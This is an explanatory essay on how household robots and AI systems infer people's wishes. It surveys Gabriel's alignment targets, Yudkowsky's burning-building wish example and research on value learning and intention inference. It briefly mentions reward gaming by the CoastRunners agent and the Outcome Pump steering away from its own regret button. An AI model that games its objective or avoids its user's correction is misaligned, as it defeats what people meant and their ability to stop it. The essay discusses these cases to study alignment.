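At ten in the evening, the woman tells the robot, "Fill my cup with coffee." She thinks the coffee is decaffeinated, but it isn't. She usually takes two sugars but keeps saying she wants to give them up. She has been sleeping badly. The coffee belongs to her lodger, who has asked her not to use it.

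| Target | What the robot does, in general | What it does with the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Fills the cup to the brim, so that she can't lift it without spilling |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Leaves some room at the top |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Adds two sugars |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | Makes herbal tea, because she wouldn't want caffeine this late |
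| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Brings a little water and encourages her to go to bed |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her standards or society's | Leaves the lodger's coffee alone |

Gabriel finds problems with every target. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly that. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, a program trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following people's intentions avoids such mistakes, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on it, but people can intend harmful or foolish things.

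A person's behaviour can be misleading too. She may be addicted, or unaware of what her choices will lead to. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. Behaviour also provides little evidence about rare situations, such as a kitchen fire. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough, since people click on links that neither benefit them nor reflect their values.

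Better information wouldn't solve everything, because a rational and well-informed person may still want to hurt someone. A robot that served her interests instead wouldn't help her harm herself, but it might take the lodger's things whenever she would benefit. Gabriel favours values, or more exactly moral principles, partly because they can combine the other targets. A principle might, for example, let people direct the machine as they like unless this harms someone else. This leaves open who chooses the principles. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes that values are the criteria people use to make choices, except those that are only a means to something else.

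For household tasks, expressed intentions seem the best starting point. They include the unstated directives, and they leave the woman in charge of her own evening. The other targets can give the robot a reason to speak up. If it told her that the coffee contained caffeine and belonged to the lodger, she could decide for herself, and most of the conflict in the table would disappear. (When a robot should ask or object, and when it should just get on with the job, is a separate problem.)

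### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that adding missing details one at a time can't make an instruction to a powerful enough device safe. He imagines a man in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The man has an "Outcome Pump", a mindless device that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. He can't enter his wish in English, so he points the device at a photograph of his mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre.

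The device also has a button for the user to press if he regrets his wish, and it avoids futures in which he presses the button. A burning beam falls on him as he reaches for it.

Yudkowsky's argument has roughly five premises:

1. There are many more ways to bring about an outcome than the person making the wish can think of, and a powerful device can use them.
2. The device chooses among them only by the criterion it has been given.
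3. People care about many things, which don't reduce to a single one such as happiness.
4. They overlook most of these when they make a wish, because they never even consider the plans that would violate them.
5. They can't predict which of their values will matter, because that depends on which plan the device uses.

Yudkowsky supports the third premise by varying the rescue. The son cares about his mother's life, health and state of mind. He would rather a firefighter led her out than a giant purple monster seized her, but he would prefer the monster to letting her burn. He would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog to save her. Patches don't work because of the fifth premise. If the son forbids explosions, his mother may fall from a second-storey window and break her neck.

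Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains "an entire human morality". A wish-granter is safe only if it judges outcomes by the same criteria as the person making the wish, and then it wouldn't need to be told anything.

In a note from May 2024, he adds that the argument concerns how much has to go into what a powerful AI wants. He never meant that such an AI couldn't understand or predict human values. A chatbot that can explain why nobody should blow up the building therefore doesn't refute him. (Whether a machine that understands a wish will act on it is another matter.)

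The likelihood of the explosion depends on how strongly the device favours some futures over others, as well as on what the wish leaves out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that firefighters will bring the mother out alive within twenty minutes, a 5% chance that they will bring her out dead, and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion will throw her out. If the son wishes only for her to be outside within twenty minutes, and the device discards every future in which she isn't, her chance of survival is about 80% and the chance of an explosion is only about 1 in 250,000. An explosion would be as likely as a live rescue only if the device favoured it 200,000 times as strongly, which might happen if the device gave extra weight to every additional metre between her and the building.

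Gabriel mentions a design based on a similar idea, the *quantilizer*, which may treat all outcomes in a top tier as equally acceptable instead of pursuing the best one. But even the son's modest wish has a one-in-five chance of producing a corpse, because he forgot to include the word "alive" in it.

### Helping strangers

People do jobs for strangers every day without knowing all their values. A taxi driver can take a passenger to the airport without knowing her religion or whether she would sacrifice a dog to save her mother. This is a serious objection to the claim that no wish is safe unless it spells out a full set of values.

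Yudkowsky could reply that the driver already has human values, so the passenger doesn't have to tell him not to drive along the pavement to save time. He makes much the same point about asking a person to rescue the mother, since it wouldn't occur to anyone to blow up the building. But the driver and passenger need to share only the values that bear on driving, and they may disagree about a great deal of morality and still have a good journey. The driver also has limited power, with one car and perhaps half an hour, and he can ask the passenger which terminal she wants.

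The objection therefore succeeds for small tasks and weak helpers. A kettle doesn't need values to boil water safely, because it can do almost nothing else. The makers of a household robot can limit its speed, its strength and the rooms it may enter, and each limit rules out some bad plans even if the robot can't detect what is wrong with them. But a robot that can use a stove can also start a fire, and the more of the house it controls, the more of its owner's values it will need. Yudkowsky's conclusion is most convincing for an open-ended wish given to something extremely powerful.

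Very young children also help people without much of a moral theory. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had adults try and fail at simple tasks in front of 18-month-old infants. In one task, an adult tried to pull a toy dumbbell apart, but his hand slipped off the end. Given the toy, these infants pulled it apart about as often as infants who had seen an adult succeed, and much more often than infants who had seen neither the attempt nor the success. They had never seen the completed action, so they must have inferred it from the attempt. Far fewer infants completed the action when a mechanical device made similar movements and slipped off in the same way.

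Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether infants of that age would also help without being asked in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006). In one situation, an adult accidentally dropped a marker and reached for it in vain. In another, the adult bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet while carrying a pile of magazines. Of 24 infants, 22 helped at least once in ten such situations, usually within seconds and before the adult had looked at them or mentioned the problem. They were much less likely to return the marker if the adult had thrown it down on purpose, although it was lying in the same place. Three young chimpanzees helped when the adult was reaching for something, but not reliably in the other kinds of situation.

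These 18-month-olds could infer a purpose, and an unspoken wish for help, from a few seconds of behaviour. That supports the view that a helper doesn't need a full account of human values for a small task. But the experiments didn't test whether infants know what to avoid while they help.

### Robots and indirect instructions

Robots are beginning to handle requests that people only imply. *IntentionVLA* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot arm in an office with both direct instructions, such as "Put the phone on the charger", and indirect ones, such as "My phone is out of battery". The robot had five objects in front of it, and the instruction implied only two of them.

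The researchers had GPT-4o analyse what people probably wanted in recorded office scenes, then trained their model on these analyses. When the model receives an instruction, it first writes a short note, such as one to move right towards the phone, and uses it to guide the arm. The table gives average success rates for six tasks, with ten trials per task for each kind of instruction.

| Model | Direct instructions | Indirect instructions |
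|---|---|---|
| IntentionVLA | 48.3% | 45% |
| π0 | 30% | 20% |
| ECoT | 21.7% | 16.7% |
| CogACT | 41.7% | 6.7% |

CogACT is the clearest example of a robot that can do a task but doesn't understand the request. The researchers had trained all four models, not only IntentionVLA, with indirect instructions. When they used indirect instructions that weren't in the training data, IntentionVLA's success rate fell to 30%, still more than twice ECoT's 13.3% and π0's 8.3%.

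Each task had only ten trials, so the results for single tasks are unreliable. IntentionVLA put the phone on the charger nine times when told to do so directly but only three times when told that the battery was empty. Yet it did slightly better at handing over the phone when the request was indirect. The other five tasks involved putting an object on a hand, so the robot often had to work out little more than which object the person wanted. In a kitchen, "I'm thirsty" could call for a wider range of actions.

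### Succeeding without the words

A robot can also get a task right without using the instruction. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model with camera images but no instructions, and tested it on 24 simulated household tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions.

The researchers blame the way engineers collect training data. An operator usually demonstrates one task over and over in the same scene, so whenever there is a cabinet in the picture, the instruction is to open it. Lian and colleagues express the problem with Bayes' rule, where v is the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the action:

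π(a | v, ℓ) = p(ℓ | a, v) × p(a | v) / p(ℓ | v)

If the image is enough to predict the instruction, knowing the action as well adds almost nothing, and p(ℓ | a, v) is almost the same as p(ℓ | v). The two terms nearly cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving approximately p(a | v), the probability of the action given the image alone, so the instruction has almost no effect.

In another set of tests, the same scene allowed several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on the stove. The model without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the model with them. VLAs can therefore learn to use words when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. But a test in which each scene has only one obvious task can't show whether a VLA is using its instructions.

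To address this, Lian and colleagues train two branches of the model together, one that predicts the action from the image alone and one that predicts it from the image and the instruction. The training rewards the model when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to guess than it would be from the image alone. On the original 24 tasks, this raised the success rate from 47.8% to 52.6%. With a real arm and four kinds of vegetable, the robot moved the right one in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the same model without the new training.

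### Telling the robot how

Putting an unstated limit into words, once a robot has inferred it, may not be enough to make the robot observe it. In the two-model arrangement that Google DeepMind uses, the VLM could send the VLA an instruction to lift the pan slowly and keep it level, but this works only if the VLA follows instructions about how to do a task as well as what to do.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* with five VLAs, including LangForce. They collected failed attempts at simple tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and had another AI model watch each failure and write a short correction. They then reran each attempt from the same starting position, either with a new random seed, which slightly varies the robot's movements, or with the old seed and the correction or its opposite added.

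| Share of failed attempts that succeeded when repeated | New seed, no correction | Correction | Opposite of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs (390 failures) | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better (294 failures) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The robots did best without advice, though this comparison is slightly unfair to the corrections because the corrected runs reused the seed that had already led to a failure. The comparison between good advice and its opposite is more revealing, and good advice didn't clearly do better for any of the five models. In a further experiment, a second model generated the robot's next instruction throughout the task, which lowered success by about 13 percentage points for the general VLAs and 17 for the other two models.

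Park and colleagues suspect that the training data are again the cause. Each demonstration comes with one sentence for its whole length, so a VLA may learn to treat the sentence as a label for the task. They retrained the models with a separate sentence for each part of the movement. The arm then moved in the direction the correction specified in about 84% of cases, compared with about 53% for models trained without these sentences. Chance would be 50%.

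This didn't help with less familiar instructions. In one test, a transparent barrier that the camera couldn't see blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction told the robot which side was open. The robots completed the task only when the gripper passed over the barrier. When the instruction said which end of the carrot to grasp, even the retrained models did no better than chance. The sentences used to retrain them were mostly about directions and rarely mentioned parts of objects.

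The study covers only one simulated arm and short tasks. Some of the advice may also have been wrong, although 44 of the 50 corrections that the researchers checked fitted the failure. If the results hold more widely, a robot's VLM might correctly infer that the woman doesn't want boiling water on the floor and pass this on in plain English, yet the VLA might lift the pan no more carefully than before.

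### What a room can show

A robot may be able to discover some unstated limits before anyone says anything. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues point out that people have usually been living in a room before a robot arrives, so the state of the room already reflects what they want. If a fragile vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, people have probably taken care not to knock it over.

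Their method asks how the room could have got into its present state. For each set of preferences the people might have, the robot considers the possible histories that would end with the room as it is now, and adds up their probabilities:

P(room now | preferences) = sum of P(history | preferences) over all histories that end in this room

It then uses Bayes' rule to work out which preferences are most likely. Like the general method of learning wishes from behaviour, this requires a rationality model, which is an assumption about how people's wishes lead to their actions.

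Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that a family does or doesn't care about the vase. If they didn't care, they would have a 2% chance of knocking it over each time they crossed the room. If they did care, they would walk round it, and it would have a 99% chance of still standing. A vase that nobody cared about would have only a 13% chance of surviving 100 crossings, so if the vase is still standing after that many, the robot can be about 88% sure that the family cares. If the vase had survived only five crossings, the probability would rise only from 50% to about 52%.

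Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the robot was told only to reach a door, and the shortest route went through a vase. A robot that followed the instruction literally broke the vase, while one that used their method went round it. When the vase stood where a person couldn't have reached it in the time available, the robot using their method learned nothing about it and broke it. In another world, the robot had no instructions, but it inferred from a basket of apples that someone had been picking them and wanted more.

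In these tests the robot knew exactly how its world worked and roughly how long the person had been there. A real kitchen is harder to interpret. A family may leave dirty plates in the sink because washing up is tiring, and a robot that ignored that effort might conclude that they want the plates dirty and leave them there. The method also can't reveal a limit on the robot's behaviour that has never affected the room. For example, the position of the woman's phone next to the hob doesn't show whether she minds the robot reading her messages.

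## Inferring a wish from behaviour

A robot can learn what people want from an unbroken vase only if it assumes that they act on their wishes. The same assumption lets it learn by watching them. If the woman leaves her dough and hurries to the hob, the robot can infer that she probably wants to do something about the pan.

Researchers call it *value learning* when a machine infers a person's reward function, or her values more broadly, from what she does, says or shows. Every method of value learning, like the method for the vase, needs a rationality model. Without one, the robot would have no reason to think that someone who hurries to a pan wants to stop it from boiling over rather than watch it happen.

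### Working back from an action

Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another by doing this in reverse. They see what someone does, then work out which goal would have made it sensible. The proposal is a version of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

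The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The earlier kitchen calculation used invented likelihoods, but here a planning program calculates them. Until the person reaches her goal, the program penalises each step in proportion to its length, and it also penalises standing still. The best plan is therefore the shortest route. People don't always take it, so the program gives better steps a higher probability without ruling out the others.

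Baker and colleagues compared this model with the judgements of 16 people, who watched a dot move through a simple maze. The dot represented an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. A wall, sometimes with a gap, stood in its way. Each clip stopped before the alien arrived, and people rated how likely each place was to be its goal.

The gap in the wall changed people's judgements about where the alien was heading. A was in the top right corner and B in the bottom right, and the wall rose from the bottom edge. When the wall was solid, the alien had to go over the top to reach either place, so people thought A and B about equally likely. When there was a gap and the alien still went over the top, they thought B much less likely, because an alien heading for B would have taken the short cut. The alien moved the same way both times, but people judged it differently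 because of a route it could have taken and didn't.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The table shows the correlation of four models with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model assumes | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| The alien has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
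| The alien may change its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The alien has one fixed goal but may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| The alien's goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule about the last movement did well because most paths made the goal fairly obvious. It did badly when the alien's latest steps fitted A and B equally. People who had seen the alien ignore the gap still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but under the rule, which doesn't use earlier steps, the two were about equally likely.

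A model that assumes a person has one fixed goal can explain a sudden turn only as carelessness. If the woman set off to answer the phone, noticed the foam and turned towards the hob, a household robot using this model would misjudge what she wanted. It would still treat her first few steps as evidence of her goal, although she no longer cared about the phone.

These experiments compare the model with people's judgements, so they don't show how often either would be right about a real person. The maze also had only three possible goals. The model assumes that the alien knows the layout, but the woman might walk to the fridge for milk because she doesn't know that it has run out. Hoffman and colleagues found that existing robots that infer people's intentions are similarly restricted, usually dealing with limited domains and looking only a short time ahead.

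### Behaviour as a choice

People do more than walk towards things. They push a robot's arm aside, tell it to stop or show it how to do a job. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, found a way to treat all of these alike. Each behaviour is a choice, c, from a set of options, and a person is more likely to choose an option the more reward it brings:

P(c | reward function) = exp(β × reward of c) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

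Here exp(x) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power x, and β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. If β is 0, she picks at random. As β grows, she comes closer to always picking the best option, and the robot can then rule out any reward function under which another option would have been better.

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using this formula. Suppose the robot knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best one on average. The formula describes the pattern of choices that fits this fact with the fewest further assumptions about her.

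A reward function scores what the robot does, so it cannot score a word or a gesture directly. The robot also needs a rule that converts each option the person could choose into robot movements. Jeon and colleagues call this rule a *grounding*.

| What she does | What else she could have done | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates how to lift the pan | Lifted it in any other way | Her movement with all the other possible movements |
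| Pushes the robot's arm higher as it carries the pan | Pushed it by a different amount or in a different direction | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point, with the paths that other pushes would have produced |
| Says "Avoid the rug" | Given any other instruction that the robot knows | Paths that stay off the rug with paths that fit the other instructions |
| Shakes her head | Done nothing | Changing course with carrying on |

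Jeon and colleagues discuss an off switch but not head-shakes, which work in much the same way. Someone who presses the switch could have left it alone, so the robot can infer that she preferred it to stay where it was for the rest of the task rather than do what it was about to do. It can then avoid doing the same thing next time.

A head-shake can be interpreted in more than one way. A woman who shakes her head at a robot carrying a pan could be punishing it, and studies have found that people reward and punish a robot according to whether it does better or worse than they expected. If so, the robot should compare what it did with what she expected. She may approve of it moving the pan and dislike only the speed.

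Comparing options also lets a robot do some of the reasoning that Grice described. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a person says "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moved would obey her, but she could have told it to stay still, so her choice of a different instruction is evidence that she wants it to go somewhere.

Even a reward function written by an engineer can be evidence of what the engineer wants. The simple function from the first kitchen example rewarded only getting the pan off the heat. If the robot treats that function as one of many the engineer might have written, it can infer only that this one worked well enough in the situations where the engineer tried it. The robot then stays unsure whether the engineer minds boiling water on the floor, and can be careful not to spill any.

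A spontaneous frown doesn't fit the formula well, because people don't choose it. EMPATHIC, the taxi experiment, avoided this problem by using recordings to learn which reactions go with good and bad events. Jeon and colleagues accept that their approach won't cover every kind of feedback.

### What a shake of the head is worth

Suppose the robot is moving towards the phone and the woman shakes her head. If she wants the pan seen to, shaking her head is worth 2, because the robot will change course, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she wants the phone answered, shaking her head is worth −2 and doing nothing is again worth 0. With β at 1, the probability that she would shake her head is

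- if she wants the pan seen to: exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88
- if she wants the phone answered: exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(0)) = 0.14 / 1.14 = 0.12

If the robot started with equal probabilities for both wishes, Bayes' rule now gives a probability of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 88%, that the person wants the pan. The result depends heavily on β.

| β | Probability that she wants the pan seen to |
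|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 99.8% |

A robot with β at 0.1 barely reacts, because it treats her headshake as almost random. With β at 3, a single movement makes it practically certain of what she wants, so it would be very hard to correct if she had only been shaking flour out of her hair. The formula multiplies β by the reward, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

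The set of options matters just as much. Suppose the robot believes that she could also have said "the pan". Saying this would be worth 4 if she wants the pan seen to, because it leaves no room for doubt, and −4 if she wants the phone answered. With β at 1, the probability that she would shake her head is then about 12% whichever she wants, so her head-shake leaves the robot at 50%, where it started. The evidence from the shake is cancelled out because she would probably have said "the pan" if she wanted it seen to.

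That conclusion is reasonable if she was free to speak. If she couldn't speak because she was holding a spoon between her teeth, she had only the original two options, and the robot's estimate should be 88%.

A robot that is wrong about someone's options can also mistake inaction for evidence. If she sees the robot heading for the phone and does nothing, the same calculation gives an 88% probability that she wants it answered. But if she was looking down at her dough and never saw the robot move, she didn't choose to let it carry on, and the robot would be 88% sure of something for which it had no evidence. Jeon and colleagues warn that relying on unstated options is risky for this reason. A robot knows what the options are when it shows someone two movements and asks which she prefers, but it has to guess them when she acts unprompted.

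With this formula, the robot can easily combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. If the woman shakes her head a second time, the probability rises from 88% to about 98%. This assumes that the two shakes are independent given her wish. If flour in her hair caused both, the second shake adds no evidence about what she wants.

Jeon and colleagues also used the formula to work out which kind of feedback a robot should request. In their tests, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons between two movements became more useful later. The person's choice of feedback is also informative. If she hits the off switch when she could have spoken, she probably thinks the robot has to stop at once.

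### When she knows that the robot is learning

Unlike the alien in Baker and colleagues' maze, a woman in her own kitchen knows that the robot is watching her, and she can help it learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that the usual method leaves this out.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, usually on the assumption that the person does the task as well as she can, as if she were alone. But someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she won't show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate too long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also want her to be able to explain the steps, and the robot to ask what a button does and try making coffee itself, even if the result is undrinkable.

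They add that the robot shouldn't simply copy the reward function it infers. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make her some, not start wanting coffee itself.

Their alternative is a game played by a human and a robot. The human knows the reward function, while the robot knows only how probable each possible reward function is. In every round, both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both then get the same score, which depends on the human's reward function. The robot has to choose its actions based on what it has seen, without using the score.

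The human and the robot both score more points when the robot learns what the human wants. This gives her a reason to teach it and the robot a reason to learn, even though the rules require neither.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best way to do a task isn't always the best way to teach it. In their example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while a robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ.

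Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly better. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 points, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she is thinking only of her own turn would then infer that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 points on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The same reasoning applies whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

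If a robot is designed to expect people to demonstrate a task by simply doing it, they have a reason to do it differently so that the robot learns more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach well.

They also ran simulations in which a person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to navigate on its own from a random starting point. A simulated person who sought only reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A simulated person who chose her route to teach the robot also visited other good spots. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the teaching routes. It learned best when it expected her to be moderately reliable, and learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected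 perfection, many reward functions predicted the same route, so she couldn't show it which one was right.

No people took part in these simulations, and real people may find teaching difficult. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that to teach a robot as well as possible, a person has to think about both the task and how the robot learns, which could be harder than doing the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also calculate the best possible pair of strategies, but the players could follow these only if they had agreed on them before the game. The researchers concede that this is unrealistic because the human can't be programmed.

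### Literal and teaching humans

Without such an agreement, the robot must work out what the woman wants, while she works out what the robot thinks she wants, the robot works out what she thinks it thinks, and so on. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) end this regress by looking for a way of choosing actions and a way of interpreting them that match. The woman chooses actions that will show the robot what she wants, given how it interprets them, and the robot interprets them assuming that she chooses them this way. Their model assumes that she can tell what the robot currently believes and that she makes some mistakes, according to the same formula with β.

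In one kitchen simulation, a woman wants soup, but the robot thinks she is making salad. Only the salad needs spinach, and on her second turn she waits when she could have added it. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew which dish she wanted learns too little from this and keeps making salad. A robot that expects her to correct its mistakes infers that she would have added spinach by now if she had wanted salad, and helps her make soup.

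With four possible recipes, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often each pair would finish the right dish.

| β of the simulated woman | She ignores what the robot believes, and it expects this | She takes account of what the robot believes, and it expects this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large as long as the person is fairly reliable, but in every case the robot has the right idea of how she behaves. Fisac and colleagues also note that more than one understanding can work. A woman with a red button and a blue one might press red to ask for a red object. Pressing red to ask for the blue object works equally well, provided the robot interprets it that way. Problems arise when she and the robot follow different conventions.

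Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine what happens when a robot is wrong about how a person chooses her actions. A *literal* human does what is best for the task. A *teaching* (or "pedagogic") human does what will best inform a robot that takes her to be literal. The difference resembles Grice's distinction, in that the literal human's behaviour is evidence of her wishes in the way a natural sign is, while the teaching human's is closer to a signal. The robot may not know which kind of behaviour it is observing.

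Suppose a robot has to work out whether it may cross a lawn, and starts by treating yes and no as equally likely. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal human is as likely to take the grass as the pavement, while a teaching human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees a woman take the pavement. It becomes 67% sure that the grass is off limits if it assumes she is literal, and certain if it assumes she is teaching. If she was only walking home and not trying to tell the robot anything, that certainty is a mistake. If she was teaching but the robot assumes she is literal, it just learns less than it could have.

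Milli and Dragan prove that the same holds for any game in which both players score the same. They rank the four possible pairings from best to worst, allowing for ties:

1. She is teaching, and the robot assumes so.
2. She is teaching, but the robot assumes she is literal.
3. She is literal, and the robot assumes so.
4. She is literal, but the robot assumes she is teaching.

A robot that is right about whether a person is teaching or literal uses the best possible response to her behaviour, so it can't do worse than it would with the wrong assumption. This settles the order of the top two pairings, in which she is teaching, and of the bottom two, in which she is literal. In the middle two, the robot takes her to be literal, and by definition a teaching human does at least as well with that robot as a literal human does. Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than taking a literal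 person for a teacher.

They then tested this on real behaviour, using data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. Participants steered through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. This second group tended to visit more of the safe colours and sometimes looped around on safe tiles.

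As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed people were teaching did worse with literal people than the robot that assumed people were literal did with teachers. But when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed they were literal also did slightly better than the other robot. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the theory had predicted that the robot that assumed teaching would do clearly better, as it did in simulations with ideal teachers.

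People seem to teach less consistently than the model expects. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal one for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. This inconsistency explains only part of the result, because 90% would still have been the better of the two scores. The rest must come from other differences between real teachers and the model, which nobody has identified.

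Milli and Dragan show that a model of people can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. In a kitchen version of their example, the woman wants either the phone or the pan on each of nine occasions, and the robot assigns them equal prior probabilities. On the three occasions when she wants the phone, she reaches for it twice and glances at the counter once. On the six when she wants the pan, she picks up the oven glove four times and glances at the counter twice.

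Suppose a robot is inferring whether a woman wants the phone or the pan. One model correctly predicts that when she wants the pan, she glances a third of the time and picks up the glove two-thirds of the time. A second model reverses these figures. Under both models, picking up the glove shows that she wants the pan, so their inferences differ only when she glances. The accurate model then treats the phone and the pan as equally likely. The inaccurate model gives the pan a 67% probability, which is better because she wanted the pan in two of the three cases where she glanced.

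The inaccurate model does well here because its mistake happens to offset an error in the robot's prior, which treats the pan and the phone as equally likely although she wants the pan twice as often. With the correct prior, the accurate model would also give the pan 67%, and the inaccurate one would give it 80%, which is too high. Designers can't count on two mistakes cancelling out, but the example shows why they should test whether a robot infers the right wish as well as whether it can predict what people will do.

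Taking people literally seems the safer starting point for a household robot, because most of what people do at home isn't meant to teach it anything. However, the evidence from real people comes from one small online experiment with coloured tiles, and it concerns only demonstrations. Speech is different because people nearly always speak in order to be understood.

### Combining words with actions

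CLIPS, a system described in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), treats words and movements differently. It is designed for instructions that are ambiguous until one sees what the speaker is doing. In one example, a person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't specify how many, but the plates show that the person needs three of each.

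CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal and a plan for reaching it, with some steps for herself and some for the robot. She carries out her own steps, more or less efficiently, and may mention a few of the important ones aloud. She doesn't describe the whole plan because talking takes effort. For each possible goal, CLIPS calculates two likelihoods:

- A planning program works out how probable her movements would be if she had that goal, as in inverse planning.
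- A language model estimates how probable her exact words would be if she were describing part of the plan.

The robot uses Bayes' rule to combine how likely each goal was beforehand with how likely the person's behaviour would be if she had that goal. It then takes the action with the lowest expected loss across all the goals she might have.

The robot must infer a person's goal only from her movements and words, not from its own behaviour. Suppose it stands still while working out what to do. If it treated this as part of her plan, it would infer that she wanted something she could do without help, and would go on standing still.

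Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles and 25 simulated household problems. In the puzzles, a person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors that open only with a key of the same colour. She takes some steps and then gives one instruction, such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys. The household problems involved jobs such as laying a table, with six to twelve possible goals. The researchers also showed the puzzles to 100 people, who judged which gems the person was likely to want and how the robot should help.

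| | Puzzles: probability given to the true goal | Household problems: probability given to the true goal | Puzzles: length of the plan compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | – | – |
| CLIPS | 74% | 63% | 1 |
| Words only | 55% | 37% | 1.26 |
| Movements only | 31% | 25% | 1.68 |
| GPT-4V | 29% | – | – |

A perfect score wasn't possible, because in some puzzles nothing the person had said or done distinguished one gem from another. Using movements alone was hardly better than guessing among four gems, but using them with words was much more accurate than using words alone. CLIPS's judgements about the goal had a correlation of 0.93 with the average of people's judgements, compared with 0.85 for the typical participant.

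Inferring the person's plan helped CLIPS act on incomplete instructions. In one puzzle, the person asked for a red key but needed two to reach her gem. CLIPS fetched both, while programs that followed the instruction literally did not. In another, she asked the robot to unlock a red door when there were two. CLIPS could not determine whether she wanted the blue gem or the green one, so it unlocked the door that led to both. A robot can therefore sometimes help without identifying exactly what a person wants.

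The test conditions were favourable to CLIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the problems themselves, and when they measured how quickly the person reached her goal, a simulated person carried out the rest of the plan roughly as CLIPS predicts. CLIPS also considers every possible goal in turn, which works for four gems but not for everything someone might want in a house, and it can't ask the person which key she meant.

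The comparison with GPT-4V, a 2023 model, shows little about current models. GPT-4V received a single picture of each puzzle and no examples of how to solve it. CLIPS used even older OpenAI language models, and only to judge how well words fitted a plan.

Newer robots, such as IntentionVLA and EDITH, rely on such models for much more of the inference. Neither needs a complete list of possible goals in advance, so in principle a person can ask for something the designers never thought of.

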